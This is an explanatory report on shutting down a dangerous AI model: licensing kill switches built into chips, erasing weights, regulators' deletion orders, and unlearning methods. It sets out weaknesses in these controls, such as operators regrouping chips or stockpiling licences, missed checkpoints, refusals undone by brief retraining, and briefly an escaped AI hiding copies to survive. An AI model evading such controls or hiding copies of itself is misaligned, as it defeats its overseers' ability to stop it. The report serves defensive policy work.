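The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block goes through the same cycle independently:

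1. The block generates a random number for one use, known as a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser, which might be a national regulator, uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
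5. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit, and at zero the logic under its control halts.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing a licence, because each cycle needs one for a new number. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would have signed about 36 trillion licences, and Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit number matches one already used at about one in 10^25. The public key can only check signatures, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would let them forge a licence.

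Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. If these operations fail, the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Defenders usually have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and Petrie argues that his design reverses this. This holds only if every useful path through the chip passes through some blocks, so he recommends auditing the layout for paths that avoid them.

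The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, so each block would need roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

All of this is still an untested design, and the figures are estimates based on other engineers' published circuits. Petrie wants the blocks to withstand a secret private project with a billion dollars and expert staff that tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He considers a government that has the chips a harder opponent, because it might have influenced their manufacture or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. He suggests defending against such a government by putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

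### How long a chip keeps running

Suppose each licence gives a chip in the invented service enough allowance for 24 hours at full speed. If the authoriser stops signing licences, a chip running at full speed halts within 24 hours. A chip running at 10% of full speed can last 240 hours, or ten days, because the allowance is measured in operations, not time. A chip that is switched on but idle keeps its allowance indefinitely.

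The shutdown would also be gradual. If the 16,000 accelerators were all busy and had renewed at evenly spread times, about half would still be working 12 hours after the last licence was issued. A copy of the model stops when any one of its eight accelerators stops. If the eight had renewed at unrelated times, the chance that all were still working would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, so only about eight of the 2,000 copies would still be running. But an operator determined to defy the authoriser could regroup the 8,000 working accelerators and run 1,000 copies on them.

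Cutting the power stops the chips immediately, and they cannot compute again without new licences, because every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The authorities could therefore open the breakers for a minute and then restore the building's power, so that other users are not cut off for long. The same reset is a drawback after an ordinary power failure, because a lawful operator would need new licences for every chip before it could restart the service.

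A lightly used chip could build up a large reserve of licensed time, because the rules Petrie lists for the allowance do not include an upper limit. If a chip gets a 24-hour licence every day but runs at 10% of full speed, it uses 2.4 hours' worth and saves 21.6. After 30 days it would have 648 hours in reserve, enough for 27 days at full speed. The authoriser could prevent this by rationing licences according to use, or the designers could cap the allowance in the circuit.

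Shorter licences stop chips sooner but make lawful chips more likely to shut down during a network failure. In the table below, each chip has a capped allowance and refills it whenever half is gone.

| Full allowance | Longest run at full speed after renewals end | Longest run at 10% use | Longest outage that every busy chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
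| 24 hours | 24 hours | 10 days | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 70 days | 3.5 days |

With one-hour allowances, a six-hour failure at the authoriser would stop every busy chip that depended on it, including those running hospital services. Seven-day allowances would prevent this, but would let a dangerous model run for another week. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback if the normal connection fails. Licences of that length are too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took three days. They are better suited to disabling stolen chips or stopping an operator who ignores an order to stop.

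Renewal also requires sending some data out of the building, which worries operators who keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. Petrie puts the outgoing random numbers at about 10 kilobytes per chip. However, 10,000 blocks each issuing a 128-bit number would produce about 160 kilobytes per chip, or about 2.6 gigabytes for all 16,000 accelerators. With daily renewals, someone disguising stolen weights as random numbers would need more than a year to send out a terabyte.

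### An update for existing chips

A new chip takes years to design and manufacture. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), published a year before his hardware design, describes a licensing system that could be installed as an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that manufacturers might deploy it within a year, even to chips they had already sold.

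The firmware version counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, rather than completed operations. Clock cycles track time more closely, so light use does less to extend the licence. Petrie's sample licence permits 10^15 cycles, which last about 6.8 days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Each licence names the chip it is for and carries a serial number. The firmware accepts a licence only if its signature is valid, it names that chip, and its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. The owner can therefore collect licences in advance, which is convenient but weakens the switch. With ten unused licences, a chip could run for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes withholding new licences until the chip provides attestation (a signed statement from the hardware) that it has used the old ones. The 2025 design avoids the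 problem by making each licence valid only for the random number that a block has just issued.

The chip also needs tamper-resistant memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 to spare over a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which would rule out the shorter licences that allow a quicker shutdown.

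Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has most of the necessary protections. It checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and can block a return to an older version without the licence check. But a flaw in a single signed release would let owners who had not yet installed a later one avoid the licence check indefinitely. The firmware design also has few points for a physical attacker to overcome, whereas the 2025 design has thousands. Petrie expects attacking thousands of chips this way to be expensive and unreliable, so the firmware update might deter a thief, but not a government with a good laboratory.

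### Slowing a chip down

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into the licence, a meter that measures use, and an action that follows when the licence runs out. The action can halt the chip completely or only reduce one resource, such as the rate at which the chip moves data to and from memory.

For *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Malek (2026) tested cuts to different parts of a simulated graphics processor's memory system to find the best resource to reduce. She identified the shared memory banks, sections of fast memory that the processor's cores share, as an effective target. Closing some of them limits how much data the cores can get at once. Malek then designed a circuit that closes banks while the processor is running. She evaluated it in the code engineers use to describe a circuit before it is manufactured, so this mechanism, like Petrie's, is still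 some way from a working product.

If such a circuit slowed every accelerator in the invented service to a tenth of its normal speed, the 2,000 copies would do the work of 200. Like destroying nine-tenths of the chips, this would do little against a danger that needs only one copy. Slowing a chip therefore gives a weaker guarantee than stopping it. But a mistaken refusal would do less damage, since a hospital's service would slow down instead of disappearing. An authoriser could use both, so that chips slow down when a licence expires and halt a few days later.

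### Stolen keys, lost keys and lawful users

Anyone who stole the authoriser's secret key could sign unlimited licences. In the 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the authoriser could not replace it on chips already in use. The firmware version is easier to repair because an update can change the public key.

Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and having them keep their keys in tamper-resistant devices. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If the 16,000 accelerators in the invented service came from 16 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 1,000 of them, enough to run 125 copies of the model.

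If every copy of a key were destroyed, the chips that depended on it would use up their allowances and never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries or regions. Each backup makes permanent loss less likely but adds a place from which the key could be stolen, so no arrangement can remove both risks entirely.

The switch could also disable the chips of people who have done nothing wrong. Petrie accepts that a fault in the blocks might stop legitimate work, but says manufacturers already manage this risk for a chip's many other components. A malicious or mistaken authoriser is harder to guard against. The thousands of redundant blocks make it harder for a chip's owner to bypass the switch, but they don't prevent whoever signs the licences from wrongly withholding one.

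Nvidia's main public objection to kill switches in chips is that hackers could exploit them. In August 2025, the company said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares such controls to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged users' trust.

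Part of this objection does not apply to Petrie's proposal. Nvidia condemns secret back doors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a licensing scheme could be public, with terms that buyers know in advance. The blocks do not need to accept a remote "off" command or give anyone access to a customer's data. Nvidia also lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use its processors, but a rule limited to data-centre AI chips would spare most of these. The objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure is stronger. A hacker or hostile government that took the authoriser offline for long enough could stop every licensed chip, whatever work it was doing.

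Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government could disable. China's internet regulator had already summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Petrie thinks manufacturers might benefit, since a reliable lock might persuade governments to let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. Those customers would first have to trust the lock, and he acknowledges that outsiders could do so only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and how the keys were installed.

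### The Chip Security Act and the systems now in use

The US Congress has moved towards tracking chips and away from disabling them. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, was introduced in May 2025 with a requirement for location checks on exported AI chips. *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, also directed the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included an operating licence.

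A House committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His text drops the study of modified functionality. It also states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a device outside a permitted area), though it does not forbid kill switches. The amendment leaves out chips inside the United States, so a licensing rule based on it would not cover a rogue model in an American data centre.

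By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to keep the act in the final package, though Congress had yet to pass the bill. She writes that the act would require exported chips to have a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors inventories.

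Nvidia's position on tracking has changed as well. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That same week, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out AI computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which tracks chips but does not disable them. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and lets Nvidia verify their identity and location during government inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

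Location checks could still become the first step in a licensing system. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An authoriser could refuse a licence to any chip that failed this test.

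Customers can already buy licences that unlock additional functions on some chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as an example. It shows that licensing can work commercially, but it is a weak test of security, because a customer who avoids a fee has far less at stake than a government or criminal group that has lost access to its AI.

### What a licence leaves untouched

The blocks in Petrie's design count operations no matter which model performs them. This matters when an operator wants to replace a dangerous model with a safe one. The invented service needs 100 servers to keep its hospital and emergency customers on a backup model, so the authoriser would have to keep licensing their 800 accelerators. The licences would not prevent the operator, or an intruder, from loading the suspended model onto those servers and running 100 copies of it.

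Petrie leaves it to future research to develop licences that work only for particular weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining licences with other controls, including caps on the total computation a chip may perform and "model locking", which restricts how people can deploy a model. The paper concedes that not all of these are ready to use, especially those that need hardware changes.

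A licensing system also has no effect on chips that lack the lock. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new Nvidia chip had security blocks from tomorrow, the older ones would still supply half of that power after ten months and a quarter after 20, assuming nobody retired them. The firmware update could bring some older chips into the system, but only if their owners installed it. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would still run without a licence.

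A lapsed licence also leaves all 2,012 stored copies of the model intact, and any of them would still run on a server with eight suitable accelerators that don't need a licence.

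## Erasing the model's weights

The operator has to erase the weights to be sure that nobody can run the model again, on licensed chips or any others. Erasure is permanent, so an operator would normally suspend the model first and erase the weights only once it was certain it would never need them again. Suspension ends inference within minutes, and the erasure can then take days. The operator has less time if a thief may be about to copy the files.

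To erase a model's weights, the operator lists every copy, stops anyone from making new ones, erases the listed copies and then confirms that they were erased.

### Listing every copy

The invented service's 2,012 stored copies are all copies of one finished model. A real inventory would have to cover more.

| Kind of copy | Where it may be | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Masters and backups | The operator's storage, off-site vaults | Backup software may keep old versions of deleted files |
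| Caches | Servers' disks | A server away for repair is not on the list of running machines |
| Training checkpoints | Researchers' storage | Staff may file them under an experiment's name, not the product's |
| Fine-tuned or compressed versions | Product teams' storage | The files no longer match the original |
| Distilled models | Anywhere the operator runs smaller models | They contain none of the original weights |
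| Copies at cloud hosts | The host's disks and automatic snapshots | The operator cannot see the physical disks |
| Copies at customers and partners | Their own servers | The operator may have only a contract to rely on |

Software can find exact copies by computing each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this search misses copies that have been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular job. It also misses compressed copies. If the invented model stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding them to four bits would shrink it from a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

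Distillation trains a new, usually smaller, model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model may have the ability that made the original dangerous, so the operator has to decide whether to erase the new model too. Testing what it can do is a better guide to that decision than asking where its weights came from.

Checkpoints are easy to overlook. OpenAI discovered one still running six days after staff had reported its model family shut down. If a checkpoint is left behind, the erased model can often be rebuilt in much less time than it first took to train. Suppose the invented model took 60 days to train, and the operator erased everything except a checkpoint from day 54. Anyone with that file, the training data and enough chips could finish the training in six days.

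The standard American reference on erasing data is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In a draft released for comment that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is. They warn that an organisation without that knowledge will probably lose control of some of the disks and other media that hold the information. The guidelines therefore help with the third and fourth stages but leave the inventory to the operator.

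### Stopping new copies

New copies can appear while the operator is erasing the existing ones. In the invented service, a server with an empty disk cache would fetch the weights again from a master copy. A nightly backup could also copy the file to a new disk after the operator had finished the list.

The operator first stops all inference and blocks restarts, because a running server holds a full copy of the weights in memory and could write it back to disk. It then cancels backup and synchronisation jobs, revokes every account's permission to read the files, and closes the network routes through which they could be copied out. Each of these changes may reveal unlisted copies, for instance when a forgotten program logs an error because it can no longer open its file.

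### Clearing, purging and destroying

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records its location on the disk. The data itself stays there until other data overwrites it. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three stronger methods by how hard it is to recover the data and whether the disk still works afterwards.

**Clearing** replaces the data in every location that a user can reach, normally by overwriting it with the disk's ordinary write commands. It protects against simple attempts to read the data back through the disk's ordinary interface. At an assumed writing speed of 2 gigabytes a second, one terabyte takes 500 seconds to overwrite, and a whole eight-terabyte drive takes about 67 minutes. The 2,000 servers could all do this at once. Some organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they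 add very little protection.

Clearing is less reliable on solid-state drives, which contain spare cells and move data around to spread the wear. The draft's example is a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of cells, of which the user can reach only 900. A drive with the same proportions and just enough room for the invented model would have about 138 gigabytes out of reach, and in the worst case all of it would still hold old weights after an overwrite. Nobody could run 14% of a model, but somebody with many such drives might be able to piece the file together. If each drive held a different random 14%, 100 drives would together be missing less than a megabyte, and the model would probably still work.

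**Purging** makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, and the drive may still be reusable. Drives that support purging have dedicated commands for it, which also reach the hidden cells. The operator has to trust that the manufacturer implemented these commands correctly.

**Destroying** a drive by melting, burning or disintegrating it also prevents a laboratory from recovering the data, but makes the drive unusable. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a fragment may still be readable. Shooting a hole through a drive may also leave some of its data readable.

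Purging suits a soft shutdown best, but a failed drive may not respond to commands. If 1% of the 2,000 server drives had failed, the operator would have to destroy 20 drives, which would cost little compared with destroying accelerators.

The final edition of NIST (2025) leaves the details of most techniques to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883, from an engineers' association. However, it expands its own guidance on cryptographic erasure.

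### Destroying the key instead

If each of the 2,012 stored copies has an independent 0.999 probability of being erased, the chance of erasing them all is 0.999^2012, or about 13%. On average, two copies would survive.

Cryptographic erasure greatly reduces the number of deletions that must succeed. The operator encrypts the weights before storing them anywhere, and later destroys the key instead of the files. A typical key is 256 bits long, so there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. If all 2,012 copies are encrypted under one key, and that key exists in five places, the chance of destroying it everywhere is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that destroying a key on a drive typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive.

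Both results assume that failures are independent. But a fault in the erasure software might affect every drive of one make, so the operator would either erase every copy on its list or miss hundreds. Retrying with a different tool therefore helps more than running the same one again.

The 99.5% also holds only if no unencrypted copy exists and nobody has another copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if somebody stored sensitive data before switching on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. If an engineer once saved an unencrypted copy for a test, erasing the key would leave that copy usable.

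The second condition is hard to meet while the service is in use, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run them and so needs the key whenever it loads the model. If all 2,000 servers kept the key on disk, it would exist in 2,005 places, and the chance of destroying it everywhere would fall back to about 13%. The servers should instead request the key each time, hold it only in working memory and discard it once the model has loaded. After the shutdown, briefly cutting each server's power would clear any copy of the key left in memory.

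As with the keys that sign chip licences, keeping fewer copies makes accidental loss more likely. Splitting the key reduces the risks of both accidental loss and failed erasure. Mathematical methods can divide a key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it. Losing two shares then does no harm. Erasure fails only if three or more shares survive. If each share has the same 0.999 probability of being erased, the chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. In practice, the most likely cause of failure would then be a server or person that had once rebuilt the whole key and kept it.

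Encryption also lets the operator erase the weights without erasing everything else on the drive. A drive's own purge commands normally erase the entire drive, including other customers' data. If the drive encrypts different areas under different keys, the operator can destroy only the key to the weights. For storage rented from a cloud company, Chandramouli and Hibbard think cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge data, since the customer can't reach the physical disks.

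Destroying the encryption key can disable even copies that nobody can find, which no method that works disk by disk can do. If a thief has taken the encrypted file but not the key, destroying the key makes the stolen file useless.

### Confirming the erasure

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the technique ran to completion, which staff can usually tell from the tool's status report and error messages. Validation means checking whether it was the right technique and covered all the data. An overwrite may finish without an error and still fail validation because it missed a solid-state drive's hidden cells.

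Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each drive, recording its serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how staff verified the result, and who did the work, where and when. With certificates for all 2,012 stored copies, the operator could show what it had done to every drive on its list, but not that the list was complete. They make a similar point about organisations that lose track of drives before the drives reach the people who erase them.

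The operator keeps these records itself, so it could hide a copy by leaving it off the list. A proof of erasure, in which a device demonstrates that its declared memory has been overwritten, gives outsiders stronger evidence, but it doesn't cover undeclared memory.

### When a regulator orders a model deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models built on data they should not have collected or used. These cases concern privacy rather than dangerous AI, but they show what a government has asked companies to do and what evidence it has accepted.

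Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. It also had to delete the photos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without express consent. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

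The phrase "in whole or in part" is useful in an order to erase a dangerous model because it extends the order beyond a single named file. It would clearly cover a fine-tuned version of an affected model, and arguably a distilled one.

As proof that the company had deleted the models, the FTC required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company could keep anything that another law or a court required it to keep, such as evidence, but had to describe what it was keeping and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had deleted this material too. The FTC could also demand further reports and records, and interview staff who agreed to it. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, wrote in its compliance report that it had submitted the statements on time. It did not mention any inspection of its computers.

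Two later settlements followed a similar pattern:

- **WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022).** Its Kurbo programme had collected children's personal information without the required parental consent. The company had to destroy the information and any models or algorithms developed with it. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* quotes the same 90-day limit and the same sworn statement as in the Everalbum order.
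- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in its shops. It had to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Security Magazine adds that it had to direct third parties to delete theirs. The FTC also required its chief executive to certify every year that the company was following the order.

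A case from 2026 produced weaker evidence. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company, Clarifai reported that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, but gave its assurance about the models to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress.

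A sworn statement makes lying risky, because a false one is a crime and a former employee may expose the lie. Such a statement may be enough when a company has broken privacy rules and a leftover model would do limited harm. It protects much less well against a model that could help kill people, since the authorities might learn of a hidden copy only after someone has used it. An executive can also honestly swear that every copy was deleted when a checkpoint was missed.

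### Copies on other people's machines

The operator can erase a copy on somebody else's computer only if the owner cooperates, a court compels the owner, or someone has technical access to the computer. A contract can oblige customers to delete the weights and certify the deletion, but the operator then depends on each customer's inventory of copies as well as its own.

Governments have removed unwanted software from computers whose owners did not know it was there. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it and the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had planted it. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found that they could send infected machines a command to delete the program. The FBI tested the command to make sure it worked and did not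 disturb the computers' legitimate functions. A court authorized the deletions in nine warrants, the first issued in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

Sekoia's partners ran the same kind of operation in ten countries, sending 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers* cites a court filing that PlugX had been in contact with more than 45,000 US addresses since September 2023. One machine may use many addresses over time, so these figures don't show how many machines were infected or how many infections survived.

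The operation shows that authorities can get legal permission to delete a program from thousands of private computers and do it without wrecking them. It would be a good template for removing an escaped agent whose scaffold regularly contacted a known server and accepted a delete command from it.

The PlugX removal is a poor model for erasing stored weights. PlugX was a running program that accepted commands over the internet, whereas weights are files that don't make connections or carry out commands, so a remote command couldn't erase a copy on an unplugged disk. The owners of the infected computers were also typically unaware of PlugX and had no reason to keep it, while someone who stole a valuable model would hide it and make backups. An AI trying to survive might do the same, much faster than a court could issue warrants.

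The model's size makes running copies a little easier to find. Few home computers could run the invented service's one-terabyte model at a useful speed, so investigators could start with data centres, although stored copies could be anywhere.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A website such as Hugging Face can delete the files to stop further downloads from its site, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can withdraw the licence to use the model, which may deter companies but not criminals.

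Suppose 10,000 people had downloaded the hypothetical model before its operator asked everyone to delete it. If 99% complied, 100 would still have it, and any of them could share it again with the other 9,900. Many would also have fine-tuned or compressed it under new names. Encryption would not help, because the operator had to publish the weights in a form people could use.

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that they won't be able to erase the model, suspend it or revoke access to it afterwards. The remaining options are to control the computers people need to run the model or to address the harm they do with it. Theft has much the same effect as publication once the thief shares an unencrypted copy.

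### What the operator still has afterwards

Erasing the weights leaves in place the training data, the code and the staff who know how to use them, so the operator could train a similar, though not identical, model. If the original training run took 60 days on all 16,000 accelerators, and each accelerator cost $2 an hour, repeating it would cost about $46 million in computing alone. Erasure would therefore delay a rich company by months but might permanently stop a thief from using the model. The delay would shrink as chips and training methods improved.

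An order could also require the operator to erase the data and code, as the Everalbum order did with photos and face descriptions. But developers can often collect public data again, and nobody can erase what the staff have learned. Paravision was still selling face recognition a year after the order. In its compliance report that year, it said it had trained the technology on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from third parties. It also claimed that the technology ranked among the best in the world in independent tests.

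## Removing one capability and leaving the rest

Erasing a model destroys its useful abilities along with the dangerous one. Suppose the invented service's model helps students, doctors and vaccine researchers with biology, but also contains enough knowledge about dangerous viruses to help someone build a weapon. The operator wants to remove only that knowledge and keep the general biology. Several methods are meant to do this, and they differ mainly in whether they remove the knowledge from the weights or only keep it out of the answers.

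Researchers usually test these methods on stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge. The most common is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A successful method should lower a model's score on WMDP but not on a general exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

A model can score above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

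### Suppressed or gone

A model that no longer answers a question may still hold the answer in its weights, so ordinary questioning can't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. If it was suppressed, a little retraining or a cleverly worded request may bring it back. If it was removed, someone has to teach it to the model again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, and nobody could work that out from other facts. If a procedure has truly removed the answer, the weights it produces would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the answer been 1949. Let θ be the trained weights, U the removal procedure and Y the true answer. The information is gone if and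 only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much knowledge unlearning leaves in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and split them into five groups. After unlearning all five, they retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. The retraining cannot have taught the model the fifth group, so any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the unlearned model scores 63% and the original 70%, the recovery rate is 90%.

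The main tests used a version of Llama 3, a model published by Meta, with 8 billion weights. After unlearning, the model was retrained on 628 facts and questioned about 157 others. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, which means that most of the knowledge was still in the model but had become inaccessible.

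Deeb and Roger also taught the model made-up birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, which is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31%. Facts learned in brief, late training therefore seem easier to remove, and a developer who tests a method only on such facts will probably overrate it.

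A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge is still there, but a low one does not prove that it is gone, because a different kind of retraining might bring it out. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. Practising part of a skill such as programming improves the rest, so a good score after retraining would not show whether the ability had survived or was newly learned. This gap is serious because agents like those that attacked Hugging Face are dangerous for their skill at breaking into computers.

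Most later experiments measure how much retraining it takes to restore the ability to its old level. Deeb and Roger point out that this measurement means little unless it is compared with the training needed by a model that never saw the material. If both models learn the material equally slowly, there was probably little left to recover.

### Refusal training

The simplest method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. This works for ordinary users of a service, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding ways to phrase requests that get around the refusals.

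Brief retraining can also undo refusal training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, overcame its refusals. An operator can use refusal training to reduce misuse while it prepares a stronger safeguard.

### Unlearning by further training

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set shows the unwanted ability, and the retain set shows abilities to keep. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the first and well on the second. Three common versions do this differently:

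- **Gradient difference** minimises L = L_retain − L_forget, where each L is the loss, or how badly the model predicts that set of text. Training therefore improves its predictions on the retain set and spoils them on the forget set.
- **Maximum entropy** trains the model to treat every possible next word in the forget set as equally likely.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the model's internal activity. It pushes the activity that forget-set text causes in a random direction and holds the rest steady.

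Gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers each need only a short training run and a small set of labelled examples. However, when Deeb and Roger tested these methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on the unlearned material. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the unlearned knowledge.

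*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning for AI agents, lists two weaknesses of methods that change the weights: they can badly damage general ability, and their designers assume that a model's answers to a set of test questions show what knowledge remains. Other methods alter the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while it runs, without changing the weights. These preserve general ability, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the alterations.

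### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Better behaviour on test questions would not solve this problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues, who are not the team behind KILLBENCH, showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with an experiment in two languages. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous knowledge. They also trained a comparison model of the same design on English alone.

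The researchers then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. Anyone testing the outputs would have concluded that the Korean was gone. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Traces of Korean had therefore survived in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

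This suggests a way to get rid of them:

1. Unlearn the ability in the existing model.
2. Create a new model of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one on ordinary text.

A new model trained on the original model's outputs could inherit the dangerous ability. Unlearning the ability in the original model first makes this less likely, because the new model learns only from the outputs and the ability hardly appears in them. In some of the tests by Lee and colleagues, the distilled models relearned the ability almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material learned it.

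How well distillation protects the model depends on the unlearning method used first. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with maximum entropy, the model got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it got 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave weaker protection than distilling the maximum entropy model.

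Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. They call this method UNDO. Each starting weight is

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

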